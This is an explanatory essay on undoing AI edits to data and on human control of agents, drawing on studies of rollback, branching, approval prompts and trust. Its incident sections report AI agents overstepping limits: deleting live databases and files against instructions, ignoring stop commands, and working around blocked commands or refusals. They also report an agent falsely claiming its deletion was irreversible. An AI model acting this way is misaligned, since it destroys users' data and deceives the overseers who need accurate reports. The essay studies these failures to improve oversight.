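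Selective undo would keep the payments, but the software would have to match each one to a member, because the old table records payment dates by member. If seven of the payments came from people who live alone, the software can move each one to that person's record. The other five came from households with several members, and the data doesn't show whether a payment covered one person or all of them, so someone who knows the members has to decide. For example, if one of the five came from the person in flat 3, crediting everyone in the household would also mark the stranger in flat 7 as having paid.

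The secretary probably doesn't want to reverse the whole edit, since she asked for the address fields and the households. She only wants to correct the three errors, and each needs a different fix.

| Error | What the repair needs | What could complicate it |
|---|---|---|
| The notes are gone | The old notes, matched to the right members | Someone has started a new notes field since |
| Postcodes are stored as numbers | A change of type to text, plus the five old postcodes | Someone has updated one of those addresses since |
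| Flat 3 and flat 7 share a household | A second household for one of the two members | The shared household already has a payment |

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much later changes interfere with undoing an earlier one, using the settings of AI agents rather than tables. In each of 300 tasks, the software had to undo one change and keep a second that came after it. Restoring a complete saved state necessarily failed every time because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the second change concerned a different part of the settings. It worked in only 159 when both changes concerned the same part, such as two entries in one list. In the club's data, the notes resemble the easier case and the households resemble the harder one.

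### What a real undo requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring data exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed data. The 12 payments show that it also matters whether later changes depend on the one being reversed. The user also has to notice the problem while the old data still exists.

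A log entry that reads "removed notes" isn't enough to restore the notes unless the log also contains them. In a shared database, a user may also lack permission to restore data. On Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, workspace members with read-only access can't restore the workspace's data.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's changes to a file that somebody had since edited. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. A method that merged the saved copy with the current one kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and left the decision to a person if the edits overlapped. In a test with a small database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also deleted the new row. The secretary would find nothing wrong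 if she compared her restored table only with the old one, so she also has to compare it with the table as it was just before the undo.

Undo can't recall anything that has left the system. If the club has already posted its letters, those with a wrong postcode are on their way. If the members table feeds a newsletter service, that service may keep its own copy of the errors, and any file the treasurer exported during the week will contain them too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep data between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and notes that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible outside effect.

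Such effects may be common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. But these ratings involve a lot of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

The time limit can be short. Replit keeps a continuous history of an app's live database for seven days by default. Owners can choose a period from six hours to seven days, or 28 days on the more expensive plans, or turn the history off. If the club's data were on Replit with the default setting, the secretary would be about to lose her notes. For now, she could open a read-only view of last week's data and copy the notes from it without touching the payments. If she restored the database instead, she could later go back to an earlier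 time but not forward again, so she would need to save the current data first.

### Why "put it back" is a new edit

The secretary may type "put it back" into the chat. Whether that leads to an undo depends on where the AI gets the old values. The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes backward recovery, which returns to an earlier state, from forward recovery, which accepts the present state and works from there. Its example of forward recovery is rebuilding a house of cards after a sneeze.

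Without a saved copy, the AI has to reconstruct the earlier data. It can put back a deleted "notes" field, but it may leave the field empty, fill it with whatever is still in the conversation, or invent something plausible. It can rejoin the address fields, but five postcodes will still be missing their leading zeros. Like any edit, the reconstruction can also introduce new errors, as Laban and colleagues found when they gave models pairs of opposite instructions.

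Sah and colleagues asked a model to write changes to an agent's settings, along with instructions for reversing them. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (41%) came with a reversal that failed the researchers' checks. In 143 of these 197 cases, no reversal was possible with the operations the model was allowed to use. When it was given a larger set of operations, the model repaired 142 of the 143.

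Writing back the saved values still worked better than AI-written reversals in the 300 tasks with a later change. When the two changes concerned different parts of the settings, writing back the saved values succeeded 300 times and AI-written reversals succeeded 243 times. When they concerned the same part, the counts were 159 and 131. The AI-written reversal never worked on a task where writing back the saved values failed.

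A plain-language request can trigger a real undo if the software finds a saved version and restores it. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes such a system for the stored memory of AI agents. Its test requests were generated from known answers, so they may have been clearer than what people type. A user who types "put it back" could mean the notes, the addresses or the whole table. ChronoMem also discards all later versions after a rollback, so the user could not return to them if the system guessed wrong.

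### Transactions, snapshots and working copies

Databases could reverse changes long before AI agents started using databases. A transaction is a group of changes of which the database makes either all or none. If the AI's script fails after linking 300 of the 500 members, the database can cancel the whole group and keep the old table. But it can't cancel a transaction after committing it, or making it final. Nothing failed when the club's AI made its errors, so the database would have committed them.

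Software could hold the transaction open until the secretary has checked the result, but this works badly, as *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains. Databases are designed for short transactions, and a long one forces them to keep old versions of records that they would otherwise clear away. Transactions also have no lasting name, so she couldn't leave one and return to it the next day.

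A snapshot is a saved state of the whole database. Neon, a company that hosts databases, describes taking one each time an agent modifies an app, so that the code and the data can be restored together. If only the code were restored, it might refer to fields that no longer exist. Likewise, if the club's label template already uses the new address fields, restoring only the old table will break the template again. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to cases where an agent changes both files on a computer and data in an online service. It saves both as one version, even if the online service has no snapshot function.

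Users also have to know what a rollback covers. Replit keeps a development database, where the agent builds and tests, separate from the production database, which holds the live data. According to its help pages, rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints does not change the production database. The pages contradict each other about the development database. According to one, a rollback reverts it along with the code, but according to the page on checkpoints, this happens only if the user selects an extra option.

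An agent can leave the original database unchanged and work on a branch, a separate version that shares its unchanged data with the original to save space. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a loyalty tier to a table of customers. It adds the field in one branch, then creates a second branch from the first and fills in the tiers there. If nearly every customer ends up in the lowest tier, the agent can discard the second branch and try again from the first. Agents seem to work this way often. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents using Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

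*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which presents a small browser-based database, argues that the alternatives are poor because whole-database snapshots require too many resources as the data grows, and copying records into a temporary table means reconciling them by hand afterwards. The problem with snapshots hardly matters for a database of 500 members.

If the club's AI had worked on a branch, the treasurer would have kept entering payments in the original, and the secretary could have rejected the AI's version without losing any of them. Accepting it would take more work, because the 12 payments would have to be fitted into the new layout. *Zeta-Lite* can move a branch's starting point to the latest version of the original. Of the commercial and open-source systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt had full built-in support for both comparing and merging branches. Dolt also created branches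 much faster than Neon, but reading data from it became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. For a club, being able to compare branches would matter more than this delay, which it would hardly notice.

The easiest protection needs no special database. *How to manipulate data with AI agents using MCP* (anais, 2026) advises users of Grist, a product that combines spreadsheets and databases, to preserve their source data and put the agent's output in a separate place. The secretary could ask the AI to add the new address fields next to the old one without deleting anything. She could then hide the old field and remove it a year later.

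### When AI tools deleted people's data

In the best-known case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

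The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly said it could not be undone. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts, which say that Replit called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. He tried it anyway, and "the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", so the accounts differ slightly on the method, but both contradict the agent. If he had believed it, he might have lost data that he could still restore. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

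Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and improve its rollback system.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The Russian title quotes the AI's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." This time the AI seems to have described the damage more accurately.

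People who don't program have had similar losses. A law professor asked a Claude agent to renumber pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. As with the club's notes, the loss had nothing to do with the request. The agent said, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

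An agent can delete data too fast for anyone to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes an agent in the programming tool Cursor that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. To reverse such a change, a user needs a copy made beforehand, preferably stored where the agent can't delete it. After a deletion, the user should look for backups and earlier versions herself rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

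### Whether undo makes people check less

Companies present undo as a reason not to worry. Replit's page on checkpoints opens by promising that "you never have to worry about losing your work", and Neon tells Replit users that they can work with the agent "without fear" because they can always roll back.

*Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) argues that people who expect undo to work take more risks and so make more mistakes, including some that they can't undo. In Word 5.1, for example, a user who accidentally deleted some text and then switched to the outline view could no longer undo the deletion. Word 6 fixed this and allowed up to 100 steps of undo, but a user who went back too far could now lose all the undone work by touching the space bar before pressing "redo". The paper bases its argument on scenarios like these rather than on an experiment.

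No experiment seems to have compared how many errors people find in AI edits with and without undo. The closest experiments are in *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999). In the first, people solved a sliding puzzle on a computer, and the only change was to make the undo command less convenient for some of them. Those people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Two further experiments, one of them with an office task, imposed a delay after actions in general and had similar results. This suggests that easy undo makes people think less before they act, but it doesn't show that they would also look less carefully at an edit that an AI has already made.

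A user who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to errors should check more when undo is available, because undo shortens repairs and so finding an error saves more time. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, and a check that finds every error takes 27. If a repair takes 300 minutes, checking saves time on average when more than 9% of edits contain an error. If undo shortens the repair to 10 minutes, that threshold falls to about 4.6%.

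People may still put off checking because they think they can always undo the change later. That makes sense for errors that someone will soon notice, such as a wrong postcode on a letter, but less sense for the missing notes, which the secretary may not need until long after a seven-day history has expired.

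## Plans, approvals and step-by-step control

Undo can't recall letters the club has already posted, or restore notes whose last saved copy has expired. The secretary would do better to catch the AI's errors while it is still working, or before it changes her table.

### Control and permission

Users control a change when they can set what the AI will do, stop it, limit it to part of the data, or redirect it towards a different result. A permission request gives them less control than that. Suppose a user wants the AI to create a households table, but its planned change would also drop the notes from her members table. If the AI only asks "Allow the assistant to edit the members table?", she can say yes and lose the notes, or say no and not get the households table. She can't tell it to go ahead but keep the notes.

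A user can also control changes without being asked about them. If she locks the notes field beforehand and the database enforces the lock, the AI can't change the notes. An instruction in the chat is a much weaker safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

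Forms of control differ in when they act.

| Form | When it acts | What the user can do | What the secretary might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Before the AI starts | Add, remove or reword steps | "Group members by street and house number" |
| Preview | Once the AI has worked out the change, before it alters the data | Accept the result, reject it or ask for another | The proposed table beside the old one |
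| Approval prompt | Just before an action | Allow or refuse the action | "Run rebuild_members.py?" |
| Pause after each step | Between one step and the next | Correct a step before others build on it | The new address fields, before any households exist |
| Branch | From the start until she accepts the result | Compare, keep or discard a whole version | A second table, while the treasurer uses the first |

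Correcting the AI early takes little work, but users have less to check at that point. They can see the strangers in flat 3 and flat 7 only after the AI has applied its grouping rule to the data.

### How PISTA works

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* presents PISTA, an add-in for Excel that combines an editable plan, pauses and branches. Its designers began with a simpler version, which paused at each step, described the step in words, highlighted the affected cells and accepted corrections. Eight people used it to work out orders for a food warehouse. They liked following the agent step by step, but they had five difficulties:

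- The explanations often left out why the agent had chosen one option over another, and there was no way to ask.
- The highlighting showed which cells had changed but not the calculation behind them. Clicking through hundreds of cells to find out was impractical.
- Five people hesitated to correct a step, because they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps and had no way back.
- Three had trouble stating their requirements at the start, which left the agent to decide for them.
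- All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes", because they were often unsure what to question or what else to try.

Step size was also a problem, because very small steps were tedious to read and large ones were hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses when the agent changes data or a calculation, for example by adding a column of formulas. It also pauses when the agent makes a decision that later steps depend on, such as summarising the data in a pivot table instead of with formulas. It bundles smaller operations into the step they belong to.

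How the agent bundles changes into steps could help or hurt the secretary. If it made removing the notes a separate step, PISTA would stop and show her that step. But if the step was "rebuild the members table with separate address fields", the loss of the notes might be a detail inside a step she had asked for.

At each pause, a panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the range it reads from and the cells it fills. A lookup formula that fills 500 cells appears once, with its explanation, instead of as 500 highlights. The researchers call this a "semantic diff", which shows the operation that caused a change rather than every cell it touched. It makes a wrong formula easier to find, but it wouldn't reveal the club's false household.

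The user can then type a correction that applies only to the current step. One participant had to describe a whole price calculation in a long prompt to the plain agent used for comparison, but with PISTA typed "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7". If a correction affects later steps, PISTA opens a new branch and redoes those steps there. The old branch remains, so the user can switch between the two and compare the results.

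PISTA is also meant to help people who don't know what to ask for. Before it starts, it lists its planned actions and the requirements it has inferred, such as how to treat missing values. The user can change this list. As it works, PISTA suggests questions and possible corrections.

### PISTA against a plain agent

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 took part in the main test. Twelve were graduate students and the rest were professionals in financial analytics. Each did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with the same agent without PISTA's features. That version changed the sheet directly and then wrote a summary. Both tasks had five parts and involved looking up values with a formula, and one also involved removing duplicates.

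| Average | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Prompts per session | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |

The paper gives two different averages for prompts per session with PISTA without explaining the difference. Both are below 4.00, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

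The third row is the best evidence that PISTA helps people understand what happened. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, causes, formulas, errors and specific cells they mentioned. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). Some of it may reflect recall, since PISTA had just shown its users an explanation at every pause.

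The difference in issues detected is weaker evidence. The paper reports no significance test for it, and the count includes issues the tool flagged as well as those people noticed themselves.

Fifteen of the sixteen participants used branches, typically three times. But PISTA opens a branch automatically when a correction affects later steps, so this doesn't show that fifteen people set out to compare alternatives. Only six used the display of formulas, which the earlier participants had asked for.

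### Whether taking part beats reviewing

The researchers conclude that people need "active participation in decisions as they are made" and that better ways of reviewing finished work would not be enough. The completion rates give this little support. A difference of 0.03 on a task with five parts means one extra part completed in about seven sessions. The scores also varied so much that the study could have missed a real benefit. If a person's two scores were unrelated, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 in favour of the plain agent to 0.30 in favour of PISTA.

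The comparison also put reviewing at a disadvantage, because people who checked the plain agent's work had only the finished sheet and the agent's summary, not a list of differences between the old and new data with the exceptions first. For the club's notes, such a list might well work better than pauses, because it would show anything that had gone missing, even if the agent hadn't counted the removal as a step. Pausing may still be better than reading a summary afterwards, as the richer explanations suggest.

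Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, found a similar gap between how much control people felt they had and how well they did. They compared an ordinary chat assistant with two tools that split up a data analysis. The "stepwise" tool worked on one small goal at a time. The "phasewise" tool went through the whole task in three phases: assumptions about the data, then a plan, then code. In both, users could edit assumptions, such as a column's type or units, before the AI wrote any code.

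Eighteen people who knew Python each did two tasks with the chat assistant, two with the phasewise tool and two with the stepwise tool. The researchers had made the data messy enough that the AI failed every trial run without human help. Participants felt significantly more in control with the phasewise and stepwise tools than with the chat assistant, and found the results easier to check. But they finished no faster and needed about as much help. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants declared the task done while an error remained. They did so 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 times with the phasewise tool and 8 times with the stepwise tool, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

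Some participants avoided corrections they wanted to make, because changing an early assumption made the tool redo everything after it and discard any later corrections. One participant said "everything underneath it will drop". PISTA's branches preserve the earlier version, but the user may still have to repeat her later corrections in the new one.

The phasewise tool offered statistics about each column next to its assumptions, and these did help one participant catch an error early. In a task about Korean dramas, the participant noticed from the statistics that some shows had the genre "Unknown" and changed the assumption straight away. The secretary could have caught the postcode error in the same way if the club's AI had shown, next to the assumption "postcodes are numbers", that five postcodes began with a zero.

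### Plans that look right

A plan is harder to judge when no data is shown next to it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and carried it out. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

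Three of the six plans had faults. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted a faulty plan to produce a correct result. This trust was not always misplaced, because one of the faulty plans produced the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs.

The currency task is a clearer case. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step. Without editing, every run failed. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, even though a tutorial had explained how steps worked.

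People who could edit the currency plan did slightly better, and 10% to 13% of them got the right result. But editing tended to damage plans that were already right. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent then ran automatically, and from 89% to 82% when people supervised its actions.

Supervising each action helped most when the plan was fine but the agent carried it out badly. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could step in at that point succeeded 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Reviewing the plan beforehand couldn't have caught this error, because the agent made it while carrying out the plan. Across all six tasks, though, none of the four arrangements gave significantly more correct results than the others.

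Current models write much better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so the failure rates are out of date, but the remaining faults are no easier to see. The secretary's plan might have three steps: split the addresses, create the households and link the members. If the AI leaves the notes out of a new table, the plan has no "remove notes" step for her to cross out. She would have to think of adding "keep all other fields" herself.

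### Why a command can't be judged

Agents that run commands on a user's computer usually ask for approval just before they act. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of programming agents mishandling files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.

The way users reviewed the agent's requests contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for them to decide. Some cases involved both problems. People tend to post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports show how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

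In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of several commands, although they would change only that word. It also included an option to stop being asked about one of those commands, which can rewrite any file. Short prompts can be just as uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the file contains.

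Reading more carefully doesn't solve this, because what a command does also depends on the files and data it works on. Suppose the club's AI asks to run "rebuild_members.py", a script that loses the notes because its code leaves them out. The same script would lose nothing on a table without notes, so even a programmer could read every line and find no fault unless she knew that the old table had them.

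Blocking dangerous commands has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues describe both agents that used a second command to delete a file when the first was unavailable and permitted commands that turned out to have harmful effects. They also report that a user of the programming tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

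### Approval fatigue

People who get too many prompts stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. These practitioners can often understand the command they are asked to approve, but the secretary can't, so she has even less reason to study it.

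Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But they warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learned from such approvals would end up approving requests for a user who had stopped checking them.

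Refusing a request can also fail. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want products to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the secretary refuses "Delete the notes column?", the AI could still copy every other field into a new table, which would leave out the notes without deleting the column.

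### When the prompt is clear

Yan tested prompts that described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other 7 went beyond them.

One group of users had to approve every action. For the second group, a model let through 8 of 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

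| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Review by a model | 44 | 10 | 46.1% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group at a prompt. Participants still reported high control in all three designs.

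The action most similar to the loss of the club's notes was the unrequested, permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Although the prompt described the deletion plainly, 12 of 34 people approved it in the first group, 16 of 44 in the second and 17 of 29 in the third.

An unrequested action may be welcome. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and a real traveller might want that too. But participants in the group with rules also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

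Participants had nothing real at stake, which may have made them more willing to click. The third group is also hard to compare with the others because its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the people who joined before that.

A firm rule did work without further attention from the user. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 necessary ones. "Never remove a field" would rarely get in the secretary's way, and it would have saved her notes. However, the software would have to apply the rule to the resulting table, not to the AI's description of its planned change. Yan also had a model sort software tools by their likely consequences, using only the tools' descriptions, and in a simulation the "never" rules missed 14% of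 the tools they should have stopped.

### Running the change first and asking afterwards

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and having the user review its changes afterwards. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the changes in a separate area, so the agent sees the files as changed while the originals stay as they were. When the agent finishes, the user gets a list of the files it added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can accept or discard the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.

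YoloFS also saves the state after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. It interrupts the user during the work only for sensitive access that can't be reversed, such as reading a secret key. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, so they stayed in the separate area for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

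Whether a user catches what the agent missed depends on what the list shows her. A file-level entry such as "Modified: members.xlsx" would tell the secretary nothing she didn't know. For a table, the AI can work on a branch or a copy, and the software can then compare fields and records before it asks her anything. Her prompt might look like this:

| Effect on your data | Example | Choices |
|---|---|---|
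| Notes removed from 500 members; the new table can't restore them | "Can't manage the stairs" | **Keep notes** / Remove |
| Leading zero lost from 5 postcodes | 01067 becomes 1067 | **Keep zeros** / Accept |
| Members with different addresses placed in one household | Flat 3 and flat 7 | **Review each** / Accept all |
| 500 addresses split and 320 households created | One address, before and after | **Accept** / Change |

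She can check the effect described in each row against what she knows about the club, and she can redirect one part of the change without refusing the rest. The first row also shows that the loss is permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users whether they can reverse an action, because the practitioners in their study considered reversibility as well as the type of action.

The software can list every field that has disappeared and let her decide, without having to work out whether she wanted the notes removed. Yan's results suggest that she might click through even a clear warning, so the default choices, shown in bold, should preserve her data. If she ignores the first row, for example, she keeps a field she may not need.

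In longer jobs, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it before the AI asks for confirmation at the end. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. For the club, it might be worth adding one pause after the AI has split the addresses and before it uses them to form households. The secretary would then see that the flat number is part of the street field and could tell the AI to include it when comparing addresses.

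## Does seeing the changes lead to justified trust?

Previews, comparisons and histories let the secretary see more of what the AI did. People who can see an AI's work often say they feel more confident in it, as Jelly's users did with its schema view. They may have checked the work and found it good. Or they may trust the AI more because showing its steps makes it look careful, whether or not they check anything.

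### Trust, reliance and justified trust

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is what a person does. Reliance can differ from trust because behaviour also depends on things like workload and time. For example, the secretary might distrust the AI's table but use it anyway because the letters have to go out tonight.

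People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. They also consider resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's abilities change, and whether the person trusts the machine more for some functions than for others. The secretary has good reason to trust an AI more with splitting addresses than with deciding who lives together.

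*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted, or justified, if it results from the AI's actual ability to do what the person expects of it. Trust that matches the AI's abilities only by luck is unwarranted. Suppose a user trusts a good AI because its interface looks polished. Her trust is unwarranted because she would trust the AI just as much if someone secretly made it worse and left the interface alone.

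A display of changes can justify a user's trust if it contains evidence of whether the changes are correct. Green highlighting on every changed cell is not enough on its own, because it looks the same whether the new values are right or wrong. A list of addresses that no longer match the old table can justify trust, because it gets longer when the AI damages more addresses.

Jacovi and colleagues add that people always trust an AI to do something in particular. "It will split the addresses correctly" and "it will leave everything else alone" are separate expectations, and evidence that an AI meets one is only weak evidence that it meets the other. The club's AI split the addresses correctly for 495 of 500 members, but it also changed other data.

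### Two rates

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of appropriate reliance is that people agree with an AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. For edits to data, this gives two rates:

**correct changes kept = correct changes the user keeps ÷ all correct changes**

**wrong changes rejected = wrong changes the user rejects or corrects ÷ all wrong changes**

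Suppose an AI makes 20 changes, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second. The table compares her with four other users.

| User | Correct changes kept | Wrong changes rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 16 of 16 (100%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 16 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 20% |
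| Checks without a display of changes | 12 of 16 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 70% |
| Has a display that makes her more accepting | 16 of 16 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 85% |
| Has a display that helps her find errors | 15 of 16 (94%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 95% |

The fourth user makes more right decisions than the third, but she is no better at telling right changes from wrong ones. Her display raised her acceptance of both kinds by 25 percentage points, from 75% to 100% for right changes and from 50% to 75% for wrong ones. She does better overall only because most of the changes were right. If one of the wrong changes she now accepts is the loss of the notes, she may be worse off. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only how much people trust the AI, would make her display look like a success.

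The result also depends on what counts as one change. At the club, the wrong changes in the members table are 500 deleted notes, five postcodes and at least one household link. If only one link is wrong, and the secretary restored the notes but missed everything else, she would have rejected 500 of 506 wrong cell changes, or about 99%. If each kind of error counts once, she would have caught one of three. The second count is more useful because she makes a single decision about all 500 notes.

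Some researchers use a stricter pair of measures, for which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases can't be used to tell whether the person can judge the AI's advice.

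*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked people to decide before seeing the AI's answer. This is hard with edits to a table, because the secretary won't split 500 addresses by hand before seeing the AI's version. A researcher could ask her beforehand about a few cases, such as whether two particular members live together, and otherwise use the two simpler rates.

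Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for either measure. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with her. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more followed its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did.

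### From a display to a better decision

Showing changes improves a user's decision only if every one of several steps succeeds. The software must show the change, and the user must look at it and understand it. If there is an error, she must also recognise it and then reject or correct the change.

A safeguard can be weak even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time when the previous ones had, the user would reject only 33% of the wrong changes (0.8⁵). Software that showed every change perfectly would raise this to 41%, because the other four steps would still each succeed 80% of the time.

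The kind of display determines what the software can show. For example, a list of households whose members had different addresses can reveal the false household, but a schema view can't. The remaining steps depend on the user.

### Whether people look

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for updating lists of facts or requirements, such as what an AI assistant remembers about its user. When someone adds information, the tool highlights existing entries that conflict with it, explains each conflict, and can propose a revision of each entry. The user approves or rejects each revision.

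Twelve people used Semantic Commit on one list of 30 entries and ChatGPT's Canvas, a document editor in which the AI can rewrite the text, on another. With Semantic Commit, they triggered an average of 4 edits per task themselves, one at a time, compared with 0.65 in Canvas. They took longer with Semantic Commit (5 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds) but didn't rate the work as significantly more demanding. Half always looked for conflicts before they let the AI change anything.

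The difference in edits shows that people were more involved, but not that their lists were more correct. Semantic Commit requires approval for each change, which by itself leads to more clicks. A task counted as successful if the person finished it in time, and the tools were about equal on that measure.

The evidence on trust was mixed. Eight participants said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without checking them, and six trusted Semantic Commit more than Canvas. Yet five participants skipped parts of the list that Semantic Commit hadn't highlighted. Canvas failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and participants accepted nine of those results without checking further. They apparently assumed that nothing was wrong because they saw no warning.

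This matters for any display that lists exceptions first. If the club's software lists five damaged postcodes, the secretary will probably fix those five and may not read the other 495. Vaithilingam and colleagues preferred to highlight too many conflicts rather than too few, though the user then has to dismiss more false alarms.

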